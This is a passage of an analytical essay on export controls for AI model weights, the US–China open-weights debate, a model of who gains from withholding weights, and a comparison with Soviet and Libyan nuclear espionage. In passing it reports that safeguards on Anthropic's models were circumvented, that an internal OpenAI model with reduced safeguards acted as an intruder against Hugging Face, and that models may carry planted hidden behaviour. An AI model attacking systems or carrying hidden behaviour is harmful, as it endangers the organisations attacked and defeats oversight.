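- it ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, safety or volume of use

ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model was estimated to have met the first condition and that four, including Kimi K3, met the second. Models from DeepSeek and Z.ai have at least about one trillion parameters, and their successors may well pass two trillion. The third condition is the vaguest, since the draft names no ranking body. It also affects copiers most directly, because they need models near the top of the rankings to keep their lag short.

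The exemptions weaken these controls considerably. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that the controls don't cover technology already in the public domain, and that open-source releases of restricted models may qualify for automatic authorisation. The controls also don't cover access over a network, though they do cover installing a restricted model on servers abroad. Kimi K3 is therefore unaffected, and its successor would probably be authorised. ChinaTalk notes that developers now have a reason to publish before the rules become final, or to stay just under two trillion parameters. The ministry would not mind the second, since a model of that size would fit in about a terabyte at 4 bits per parameter, two thirds of what Kimi K3 needs.

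One part has been in force since 16 October and requires exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies before making them. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Beijing law firm's guide, counts the licensing of model weights among these transfers. Registration shows officials who is releasing what, but it is not a licence. According to a social media account tied to state television, cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still described the rest as a proposal.

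If Beijing held each covered model back for six months, a copier's lag would grow from four months to ten. The copier's horizon would fall from 50 to 18 per cent of the frontier's if horizons double every four months (D = 4), and from 67 to 37 per cent if they double every seven (D = 7). There is little sign of such a plan. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers have predicted a turn to closed models since January 2025, but open releases have continued. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as a demonstration that Beijing could stop them.

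Beijing may tolerate open releases only while Chinese models stay behind. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little for national security, because most people lack the computing power to use them at a threatening scale, and the one country that has it, the United States, already has stronger models. That argument would fail if Chinese models took the lead. Copiers would then be most likely to lose access to new weights just when those weights had become most valuable. At a court roundtable in May, the law scholar Chen Bing proposed tiered rules that would have a similar effect. Basic models would need only a simple filing, frontier models would need a security assessment, and technology that bears on national security would, in principle, not be openly released.

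China has also created an institution that could organise the supply. On 16 July, 29 countries signed a treaty to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). IT之家's *总部设上海，世界人工智能合作组织未来将鼓励共建开源生态* (2026), citing state television, reports that its planned work includes training and technical cooperation for developing countries and encouraging a shared open-source ecosystem. Members stay free to work with anyone else. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* warns that an institution able to spread a resource can also ration it.

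For now the organisation has little it can ration, because anyone can download the weights without joining and the Chinese authorities decide on export licences. It could more easily ration training courses, technical help and perhaps early access. Cheung and Wang quote a Chinese law professor, Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that adopt the models to accept Chinese technical standards too, and calls this "using technology to carry rules".

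The value of such leverage depends on how hard it is to switch models. Sharma calls a ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter "a shopper", and notes that South-East Asian developers deliberately build on both American and Chinese models. The housing ministry can easily keep the option to switch if it stores its decided claims, test cases and tools in forms that any model can use. It can reuse its fine-tuning examples with another model family, though not the fine-tuned weights. The ministry would still have to repeat the fine-tuning and the 3,000-claim test for each new model, but it could sensibly skip most releases because the claims are not getting harder.

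## What restrictions on weights delay, and for whom

The United States wrote an export rule for model weights almost two years before Beijing's draft, but has since abandoned that rule. In June 2026 the United States cut off foreign access to two models that were already in use. For much of the year, two House committees investigated American companies that run Chinese weights. Restrictions like these delay only people who could not soon get a comparable model some other way.

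### American controls since 2025

In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which imposed the first export controls on model weights. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Eighteen close allies received preferential access, countries under an American arms embargo were subject to a near-total ban, and all others faced caps on imported computing power.

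The rule exempted published weights, because a licensing requirement cannot stop foreigners from downloading a public file. Its threshold would also have missed some strong models even if their developers had kept them closed. By Epoch AI's estimates, it would have covered xAI's Grok 4 but not Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which scores about the same.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but formally rescinded it only in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The rescission was part of a new rule on chips and rented computing power, which took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski, less precisely, write that the Trump administration rescinded the rule in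 May 2025.

The Commerce Department kept its underlying legal powers, and used them on 12 June 2026 to send Anthropic an "is-informed" letter. The department can use such a letter to require one company to get a licence for a particular export, without issuing a new regulation. Reports suggest that officials acted because somebody had found a way round the safeguards on Anthropic's models, exposing their full hacking ability. The licence requirement covered every foreign user, so Anthropic withdrew Mythos and Fable worldwide. A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos, the more restricted of the two. Fable returned to international customers on 1 July with tighter safeguards.

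Legal commentators cited by Woodward and Rogoyski called this the first use of export controls against access to a running model. The United States had not generally treated a foreigner's remote use of software on an American server as an export. The department published no criteria for its decision and at first made no exception for allies. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

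With the 2025 rule gone, the United States appears to have no general licence requirement for exporting model weights. It is less clear whether the requirement for Mythos still applies outside the exempted groups. The department can send another letter at any time, and a June executive order set up a standing process for the government to review frontier models before release. Other leading developers have reportedly agreed to let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems.

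### The dispute over Chinese weights

None of these measures covered Chinese open weights. The release of Kimi K3 in July made those weights the main subject of debate in Washington. Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List. American suppliers need a licence to export to listed companies, but listing a company would not by itself stop anyone from downloading its models.

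American companies responded with an open letter dated 24 July, reproduced in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 25 signatories at launch, according to Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026). OpenAI and Google signed later, and the list now has more than 200 names.

The signatories admit that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. Their best argument against prohibition is that if attackers use advanced AI, the people who protect networks need models of similar ability. If those people depend on a few closed providers, they could lose their defences when somebody breaches a provider or switches it off. The letter came three weeks after Fable's return, so this danger was real. The signatories also have commercial reasons to defend open weights. Nvidia sells the chips that run them,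 cloud companies rent out the machines, and DoorDash uses Chinese models.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign. Amodei wrote on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban, and argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese weights would address neither of the dangers that worry him most. The first is an authoritarian government with better models than America's, which could train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army. The second is misuse for cyber or biological attacks, which legitimate American businesses are unlikely to commit.

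He wants the US government to keep advanced chips from China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He concedes that the tests would work only if China took part.

Amodei declined to sign mainly because he doubts that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he argues that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from a ban on free competitors, which makes his opposition to such a ban more credible. It would also gain from measures against distillation, so his support for those is weaker evidence.

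The strongest argument for restrictions is that Chinese models may not be trustworthy. War on the Rocks points out that China's National Intelligence Law obliges developers there to assist the state. Users can't rule out that a developer has planted something harmful in a model, and the damage would be greatest in government systems and power grids. On 20 November the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China made 12 recommendations along these lines. According to Yeni Şafak, they want to prohibit Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop companies from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants.

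Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the chairmen also propose a national programme to build American open-weight models. The programme would combine public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to American frontier models for training. Uren likes this proposal best because he thinks the bigger risk is that American developers lose the market to models that are good enough and far cheaper.

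The chairmen's proposals are much narrower than a general ban. They are meant to protect the user from the model, so Amodei's argument that a ban on business use would not stop an attacker is correct but hardly applies to them. The proposals also avoid a legal difficulty. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings said an outright ban on freely available models could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech, and suggested procurement rules instead. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that a general ban would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation, but this argument is weaker against a rule for federal contractors.

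Others want to target the developers rather than the users. In August the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington research group, recommended gathering evidence on Chinese models and acting directly to weaken the companies that make them, rather than banning the models or ignoring their risks. In June it had asked the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of release (CNAS, 2026).

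The chairmen's proposals may not get far in their present form. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so the chairmen will lose their majority in January. Some companies are acting without a law. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, though its new owner, SpaceX, also has its Grok models to promote.

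### Who finds a substitute first

The signatories and Amodei disagree about whether wide access helps defenders or attackers more. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, sets out part of that question as a model. A developer has a model that is useful for both attack and defence, and withholds it. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, then look for a substitute, and so do defenders, such as hospitals and the volunteers who maintain public software. Each group finds one at a constant rate λ per year, so the chance of having one by time t is

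1 − e^(−λt),

and the average wait is 1/λ years.

The rate combines every way of getting a substitute: developing a model, stealing one, distilling one, buying access through a middleman, or downloading a foreign release. Adversaries may use all of these, but defenders such as hospitals will not steal weights or open fraudulent accounts. Commey gives adversaries a rate of 0.95 per year and defenders 0.70, or average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. He chose these rates for illustration and did not measure them. They give the following chances of having a substitute while the original stays withheld.

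| Time since withholding began | Adversaries | Defenders | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 38% | 30% | 8 |
| 1 year | 61% | 50% | 11 |
| 2 years | 85% | 75% | 10 |
| 4 years | 98% | 94% | 4 |

Withholding weights always favours the group that finds substitutes at the higher rate, because for some time that group is more likely to have one. With these rates, the gap between the two groups' chances is widest after about 15 months. This advantage holds only on average, and in any single case the defenders would still have a 42 per cent chance of finding a substitute first.

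Releasing the model helps only those in each group who would otherwise have no substitute. After a year without the release, 39 per cent of adversaries and 50 per cent of defenders would still have none, so the release adds more to the defenders if the model is equally useful to both. If defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do, the release adds more to the adversaries. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, and after a year the release has added 3.7 times as much to the adversaries.

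### Why a faster adversary does not justify release

Even if adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, the model may help adversaries more. With rates of 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, the advantage to defenders after a year disappears if the model is more than about 1.3 times as useful for attack as for defence. Amodei thinks this ratio could be much higher in biology.

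Releasing weights also creates new attackers. Commey's third group, opportunists, have neither the skill nor the money to find a substitute, so the rate at which they find one is close to zero, and release gives them almost everything the model can do. A state agency might have had an equivalent within a year anyway, but a teenager with a grudge against a school would not. The developer can't take the weights back if the damage is worse than expected.

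Commey compares four policies: the developer can keep control of access, give selected defenders a head start and then publish the weights, publish them at once with safeguards, or publish them with almost none. Safeguards deter casual misuse, even though a skilled user can remove them.

With Commey's illustrative numbers, a head start of 1.72 years scores best, at −1.067 on a scale of social welfare where higher is better. Immediate publication with safeguards scores slightly lower at −1.112, permanent control scores −1.459, and publication without safeguards scores −1.955. Commey warns against reading the 1.72 years as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year limit he set.

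The ranking depends heavily on the inputs. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Publication with safeguards ranked first in 44 per cent of them, a head start in 31 per cent, control in 18 per cent and unsafeguarded publication in 7 per cent. Control's share rose to 32 per cent when he widened the ranges of the inputs and fell to 8 per cent when he narrowed them. Because these shares depend on his choice of ranges, they are weak evidence of how often control is the right policy. The model is more useful for showing what one would have to measure, above all the two rates, which nobody has estimated.

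A head start helps only if defenders use it. If they deploy protection at rate μ and adversaries find substitutes at rate λ, the chance that the defenders finish first within a head start of τ years is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Commey assumes that deploying a defence takes about five months on average (μ = 2.5 per year). Against adversaries with a rate of 0.95 per year, a one-year head start then succeeds 70 per cent of the time and a two-week head start 9 per cent. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by about two weeks. Because an emergency patch can take days rather than months, Z.ai's warnings about flaws probably did more good than the 9 per cent figure implies, though only for organisations that acted on them.

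### When the actors are states

If an adversary state already has an adequate substitute, withholding the model takes nothing away from it. Commey works out when release is then better for society. Let h be the harm that domestic defenders would prevent each year with the model, b its other yearly benefits, m the yearly cost of extra misuse by opportunists, I the one-time cost of never being able to recall the weights, and ρ the rate at which society discounts the future. Publication with safeguards is better than control when

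b + h − m > ρ × I.

The formula does not include the adversary's own strength. If China has an equivalent model, a government can't justify withholding one by pointing to China. It would have to argue that criminals or terrorists could use the model and that a release can't be undone.

Most states have no equivalent model of their own. Their quickest lawful way to get one is a Chinese open release, and the measured lags suggest that this route is much faster than Commey's rates imply. If an open model of similar ability appears after six months on average, this route alone has a rate of 2 a year. Adding it to both groups cuts their average waits to about four months and shrinks the difference in the table after one year from 11 points to under 2. Withholding weights then delays everyone by nearly the same few months.

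That calculation makes two assumptions that don't always hold. The first is a constant rate, which suits break-ins better than releases, because break-ins can succeed at any time, while releases arrive fairly regularly and reach everyone on the same day. The second is that the open model is an adequate substitute for the ability in question. Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at building browser attacks, and Tencent and Moonshot have since removed some hacking ability from newer models. Withholding weights probably gains the most time on abilities that publishers leave out of open models, which are often the ones a government most wants to withhold.

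A state with little compute also has to wait after the download. Commey notes that anyone can download Kimi K3, but using it requires accelerators that many lack. When he accounts for the delay between publication and use, publishing at once with safeguards beats giving defenders a head start only if defenders start using the weights sooner than adversaries do. VAPOR PANDA's campaign suggests that adversaries are more likely to be first, since a hacking group needs a few servers and a tool, while a hospital needs approval, staff and a budget.

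The same state can be both a defender and an adversary. The ministry's country has an emergency team that protects its networks and perhaps an intelligence service that attacks other people's. The June letter applied to every foreign person, without distinguishing between defenders and adversaries. It probably delayed law-abiding allies most, since they would not steal the weights or use fraudulent accounts to get around it. Those with the skill to run open weights soon had a partial substitute in GLM-5.2. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* dates its release to 13 June, a day after the letter, while another account gives 16 June.

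Hugging Face was a defender in the same position in July, though there the obstacle was the providers' own safeguards. Commey adds that Hugging Face's team had more than 17,000 recorded attacker events to analyse, and that running GLM-5.2 itself also kept the stolen credentials and attack code away from outside companies. The intruder was an internal research model that OpenAI had been testing with reduced safeguards. Commey says this one case cannot show how often safeguards hinder defenders. He suggests that national incident teams keep a tested model of their own or arrange an emergency mode with a provider in advance.

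The access cut lasted 19 days. In Commey's model, even the faster group of users would have had only a 5 per cent chance of finding a substitute in that time. The cut's larger effect may be on later attempts to restrict access. Commey lets the rates at which actors find substitutes depend on effort, and actors make more effort when an AI model of their own is worth more to them. A government that has suddenly lost access has a reason to store weights, buy chips and train staff, so the next cut would delay it less.

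Woodward and Rogoyski find a precedent in satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though Europe had been allied with the United States for decades.

### What a law can reach

Governments have the most control over hosted access, because a developer that runs its model on its own servers can turn users away. One letter stopped access to Mythos and Fable worldwide. The control is crude, though, and determined users can get around it, as Chinese developers allegedly did by using fraudulent accounts to access Claude.

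A government can forbid a developer to send unpublished weights abroad, require it to guard them better, or test a model before the developer publishes it. These rules bind the developer but not a thief, who is already breaking the law. They also don't bind foreign developers. The US government cannot make Moonshot, a Chinese developer, apply for a licence, and China's draft rules would cover exports by Chinese companies but not a release by an American one.

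Procurement rules can keep Chinese models out of federal offices and contractors' systems, wherever the files came from, but they don't affect use abroad. Enforcement would depend on knowing which model a product contains, and the chairmen's proposed list of components is meant to show that.

A government cannot recall files that people have already downloaded. It could order websites to delete Kimi K3 and forbid its citizens to keep it, which would make the model harder for new users to get, but copies in other countries would still work. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with encryption in the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon. Academic papers and open-source software spread it anyway, and the United States had largely lifted the controls by 2000.

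Unlike encryption software, Kimi K3 does not run on an ordinary computer. The November rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*. A Brazilian ministry that downloaded Kimi K3 in July can keep the files without American permission, but its supplier now needs an American licence to sell it Nvidia chips to run the model.

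## What stolen designs did for nuclear programmes

A Brazilian ministry that has Kimi K3's files but is waiting for a licence to buy chips cannot use the model. States have similarly obtained designs for nuclear weapons before they could build them. Soviet spies copied the design of the American atomic bomb in the 1940s, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Libya bought a bomb design from a smuggling network in about 2001 but had no working bomb when it gave up its programme in December 2003.

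### What the spies passed on

The most important spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team. In 1944 he worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, a way of separating uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can explode, from the common form. He then spent almost two years at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a report on a book by the historian David Holloway, what he passed on from there included a sketch of the bomb with its main dimensions and an explanation of implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a ball of nuclear material until it detonates.

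Implosion mattered because the simplest bomb design does not work with plutonium, the other bomb material. That design fires one piece of material into another, but plutonium atoms also split on their own and would start the reaction too early. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says this was new to Soviet physicists because they had no plutonium to measure. The warning kept them from pursuing a failed design that Los Alamos had worked on for months.

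Other spies supplied overlapping information. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report to the US Congress, describes a Los Alamos machinist, David Greenglass, who sketched moulds for the bomb's explosive charges, and a British physicist, Allan Nunn May, who handed over uranium samples. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old at Los Alamos, also described implosion to Soviet officials, according to Babel's *The first nuclear bomb of the USSR was a copy*. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (2019) reports that historians exposed another spy, Seborer, only about 70 years later. A theft of model weights could also stay secret for a long time.

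The stolen information was of little use until the Soviet state committed resources to using it. A British report concluding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but Stalin did not order even a small research project until September 1942. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. As late as May 1945, Beria and the project's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, asked for only about 400 more people at Kurchatov's laboratory. Stalin gave the bomb top priority two weeks after Hiroshima.

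### How much time the theft saved

The first Soviet bomb copied the American plutonium design. Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose it because they were under pressure to finish quickly.

The Joint Committee estimated in 1951 that Fuchs, Greenglass, May and another physicist, Bruno Pontecorvo, had together advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. Carnegie Quarterly reports that, on the best estimates, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence. On that basis, the theft saved roughly two or three years of a project that would have taken six or seven. History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs*, a popular account, calls two years a conservative estimate. These estimates can't be tested, but they agree fairly well, and none implies that the Soviet Union would have failed without the spies.

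A simple calculation explains why the saving was limited. If designing the bomb takes D years, making the material takes M years and the two run side by side, the first bomb is ready after

max(D, M)

years. A stolen design shortens D, but once D is less than M, shortening it further saves nothing.

The dates suggest that the Soviet project had a bomb design ready before it had the plutonium. The encyclopaedia article *Soviet atomic bomb project* dates the start of the plutonium-producing reactor to mid-1948 and the first plutonium metal to mid-1949. According to the Presidential Library's *The first Soviet atom bomb was tested*, engineers had already tested the bomb's mechanisms by dropping it from an aircraft without its plutonium. A train brought the plutonium to the test site on 21 August, eight days before the explosion.

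Fissile material was hard to make mainly because of shortages. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where to get uranium. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts that the American general Leslie Groves had secured 97 per cent of the world's known supply. Khariton found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov thought it saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. That one lucky find may thus have saved about half as much time as all the spying did.

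Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that faults closed the first Soviet production reactor for a year. The stoppage was probably shorter, given how soon the plutonium appeared. By 1951 the project involved over 600,000 people. About half of them found and mined uranium, and another 200,000 worked in construction. The remaining 100,000 or so included the weapon designers and the workers in the enrichment and plutonium plants.

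Spying helped with production too. The United States had built three kinds of uranium-separation plant before learning that gaseous diffusion was by far the best, and Fuchs passed on detailed figures about that process. Even so, the Soviet Union obtained no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Britain's experience also suggests that knowledge was not the main constraint. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos with official permission, and Fuchs worked in the British programme until his arrest in 1950, but Britain did not test a bomb until October 1952.

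Gordin agrees that uranium supply, weak heavy industry and civilian needs slowed the Soviet project most. He thinks American forecasters were wrong mainly because they did not expect Stalin to force the economy to overcome these obstacles. They also left espionage out of their estimates. In September 1948 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the probable date of the first Soviet test, almost four years later than it actually happened.

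Stolen ideas could also turn out not to work. In 1948 Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the American physicist Edward Teller's early concept for a hydrogen bomb. Yakov Zeldovich's group received it, but another group, which included Andrei Sakharov, did not. The first design the Soviet Union tested, in 1953, was Sakharov's, and Teller's early concept never led to a working bomb. Stealing an AI developer's unfinished research carries the same risk, but stealing its released models does not, because they already work.

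### What Libya lacked

Libya bought its technology from Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had taken centrifuge designs from a European enrichment project in the 1970s. A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas so that the heavier atoms drift outwards and the uranium-235 collects nearer the centre. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers link many of them into a cascade. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on its inspections in Libya, gives an unusually full inventory of what the country had.

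| Step | What Libya obtained | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Raw uranium | 2,263 tonnes of concentrate | Nothing |
| Conversion to gas | About 2 tonnes of gas, and a partly assembled plant for other uranium products | Any ability to make the gas |
| Enrichment with older centrifuges | 20 machines and parts for 200 more | A complete cascade |
| Enrichment with newer centrifuges | Two machines, and many parts from an order for 10,000 | The rotating parts |
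| The weapon | Documents on design and manufacture | Any ability to make the components |

Libya received the older centrifuges in 1997 and reported its first successful test of a single machine in October 2000. It began assembling cascades later that year but took them down in April 2002 for security reasons, before any was complete. Parts for the newer centrifuges started arriving in quantity that December, but they were useless without rotors, which have to be extremely strong and precisely balanced.

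Libya was short of staff as well as parts. When Khan first offered centrifuge technology in January 1984, a Libyan official turned him down because the country lacked the staff to run such a programme. "The Libyans didn't seem very competent at this," the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis said in the Los Angeles Times' *Details told of Libya's nuclear bid*.

Libya might have got further with more time. United Nations sanctions had delayed its purchases in the 1990s, and it had owned the weapon documents for at most two years when it ended its nuclear programme. But the Wisconsin Project judged in *Libya's Nuclear Update* (2004) that Libya still seemed years from a weapon.

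Pakistan started from the same stolen centrifuge technology, but the designs were far more useful there because the state could build from them. It had trained engineers, a network of foreign suppliers and a government that made the bomb a priority for decades, and it was enriching uranium for weapons in the 1980s.

### Whether weapons have become harder to copy

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (International Security, winter 2018/19) that copying has become harder since then. They say a modern weapon has so many interdependent parts that an imitator runs into many of the inventor's problems again. Much of the solution is in the experience of the teams that built the weapon, which stolen documents leave out. The imitator also needs laboratories, test facilities and skilled suppliers before it can use what it steals. In their view, this undercuts the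 assumption of many scholars that latecomers have an advantage because imitating an invention costs less than making it.

Before the First World War, Germany quickly matched HMS Dreadnought, Britain's revolutionary battleship, largely with the industry it already had. China had much more trouble matching the American F-22 stealth fighter, even though it had hacked American defence companies extensively. Its own stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, about 12 years after the F-22, and still used engines of Russian origin.

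International Security published replies by Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh in 2019. One objection relevant to AI is that a rising power does not have to match its rival's weapon exactly, because a somewhat different or worse one may be good enough in large numbers. By the mid-2020s, outside estimates put China's J-20 fleet above America's F-22 fleet, which has fewer than 190 aircraft. This weakens the claim that China cannot catch up but does not show that copying is easy, since China took more than a decade and drew on the world's second-largest economy.

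The other objection is that a stealth fighter is an extreme case. Horowitz argued in 2018 that AI should spread faster than specialised military technology if commercial companies lead its development. Published weights have since sped up the spread further, though only of the model itself.

Someone who steals a finished weapon must normally still learn to manufacture it. In 1944 several American B-29 bombers landed in the Soviet Far East, and Soviet engineers took one apart. Their copy, the Tu-4, flew in 1947, but Soviet factories still had to build each additional aircraft. By contrast, a second copy of Kimi K3 takes only disk space and is identical to the first.

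The argument about complexity therefore applies to training the next model, where experience matters a great deal, but not to running an existing one. It also applies when an armed force builds a copied model into a fighter or an air-defence network, because the surrounding sensors, software and test data are as hard to copy as before.

### How weights differ from a bomb design

The largest difference between the two kinds of theft is that copying model weights avoids most of the cost of making a model, while stealing a bomb design avoids only a small part of the cost of making a bomb. Stephen Schwartz's *Atomic Audit* (1998), a study of American nuclear spending, puts the cost of the wartime bomb project at about $1.9 billion. The two main sites for making uranium-235 and plutonium took more than 80 per cent of the money, and Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, took about 4 per cent.

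The IAEA noted that much of the Khan network's sensitive information, including material on weapon design, was in electronic form, and found this disturbing because it made the information easier to spread. Model weights can also be copied as files, but they can perform tasks once they are on suitable chips, whereas a weapon design is a set of instructions that the recipient still has to carry out.

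Model weights are also easier to check than stolen bomb designs. Beria could not tell whether the reports from London were genuine, and Soviet physicists had to repeat much of the work to be sure. A ministry can find out within a day whether Kimi K3 solves its test problems, but not whether the developer planted hidden behaviour in the model.

A state with weights but no accelerators is in much the same position as Libya was without rotors. Accelerators are easier to get, however, because they are commercial goods that many states can buy or rent, even if some need a licence. A small amount of hardware is also useful. Half the plutonium needed for a bomb produces no nuclear explosion, but a single server can run a complete copy of Kimi K3, and each further server lets more people use it.

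Scale matters for both nuclear weapons and AI models. Moscow also learned from Fuchs how few bombs the Americans had. The United States had nine in 1946 and 56 in 1948, too few to pose a serious threat to a country as large as the Soviet Union, and Soviet negotiators took a hard line. The Soviet arsenal was also small at first, with 29 bombs of the first type by 1951, according to the encyclopaedia article *RDS-1*. But a bomb in storage still deters an enemy, whereas a model costs money to run, and the cost grows with use.

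The nuclear comparison fails most clearly on how long a stolen design stays useful. A bomb built to the 1945 design would still destroy the centre of a city, so one successful theft gave the Soviet Union a weapon that stayed useful for years. A copied model stays useful that long mainly for routine work, and a state that wants to stay close to the frontier needs a new copy every few months.

Inspection is also harder for models. IAEA inspectors found particles of enriched uranium on Libyan equipment and used samples from Pakistan to conclude that the particles had come with imported parts. A server running stolen weights leaves no comparable trace and looks like any other server.

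The need for skilled people is the part of the nuclear comparison that applies best to AI. Zeldovich and Khariton had calculated in 1941, before any British or American secrets arrived, that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235, so Soviet physicists could understand what the spies sent. Libya had nobody who could do the same. Running a copied model takes fewer and more ordinary specialists than building a bomb, but a ministry without them would be in much the same position as Libya.

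Stolen weights and stolen bomb designs help different states most, though. The bomb design helped the Soviet Union, which could have built a bomb without it a few years later, and did almost nothing for Libya, which could not. Stolen weights save a few months for a state that already trains strong models, but they give a working model to a state that could never train one. Only the state that already trains strong models can build the successor itself, as the Soviet Union did with Sakharov's hydrogen bomb.

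## Compute, talent and weights as measures of a balance

A state that can run stolen weights but cannot train their successor is hard to place in a ranking of AI powers. Analysts usually rank states by their chips or researchers. These inputs measure latent capability, so the ranking can misjudge what a state with copied weights can do now.

### The case for counting chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can regulate AI through compute because it is unusually easy to find, count and withhold. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, which is hard to hide. Chips have known speeds and memory sizes, so inspectors can add them up. An owner can keep others off its chips, and a chip running one job cannot run another at the same time. A few companies control the hardest steps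 in making chips. Researchers are much harder to compare, and data, algorithms and trained models spread by copying.

To be a good measure of power, chips must be linked to capability as well as easy to count. One link is training. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, and the models reliably improved. The other link is inference, since a state that wants to use a model widely needs chips for every answer. Sastry and colleagues thought that most AI compute already went to inference, though Anthropic now uses only a minority of its compute to serve customers.

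In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, expect a state's power to depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. They call chips the currency of economic power. They also cite a correlation of more than 95 per cent between a model's training compute and its benchmark scores, and say the underlying pattern has held over fifteen orders of magnitude.

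That correlation is less precise than it sounds. If models are spread evenly over R orders of magnitude of compute, and the correlation is r, then someone who infers a model's compute from its score will typically be wrong by about

(R / √12) × √(1 − r²)

orders of magnitude. With r = 0.95, that is a factor of about 20 if the models span all fifteen orders, and a factor of about three if they span only five. Compute therefore easily separates a model from 2012 and one from 2026, but it is a rough guide to two rivals whose compute differs tenfold. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched xAI's Grok 4 with far less.

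### The case for counting researchers

Skilled people help explain results like Moonshot's, because they determine how much a lab can produce with a given stock of chips. The best-studied team is DeepSeek's, whose contributors' careers Zegart and Johnston traced in 2025 in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*. Only 24 per cent had any ties to the United States, and most of those had spent just one year there. The 31 most important contributors averaged over 1,500 citations, which suggests that DeepSeek relied on established researchers. Zegart and Johnston conclude that American policy pays too much attention to compute and export controls and too little to the competition for people.

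Their 2026 update covers 271 DeepSeek researchers. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 인재 파이프라인, 미국이 배우기 시작했다*, a South Korean article about the update, 145 of them had no experience outside China. A country with good universities can evidently build a strong team without recruiting from abroad. Ranking companies by their chips would have placed DeepSeek far too low.

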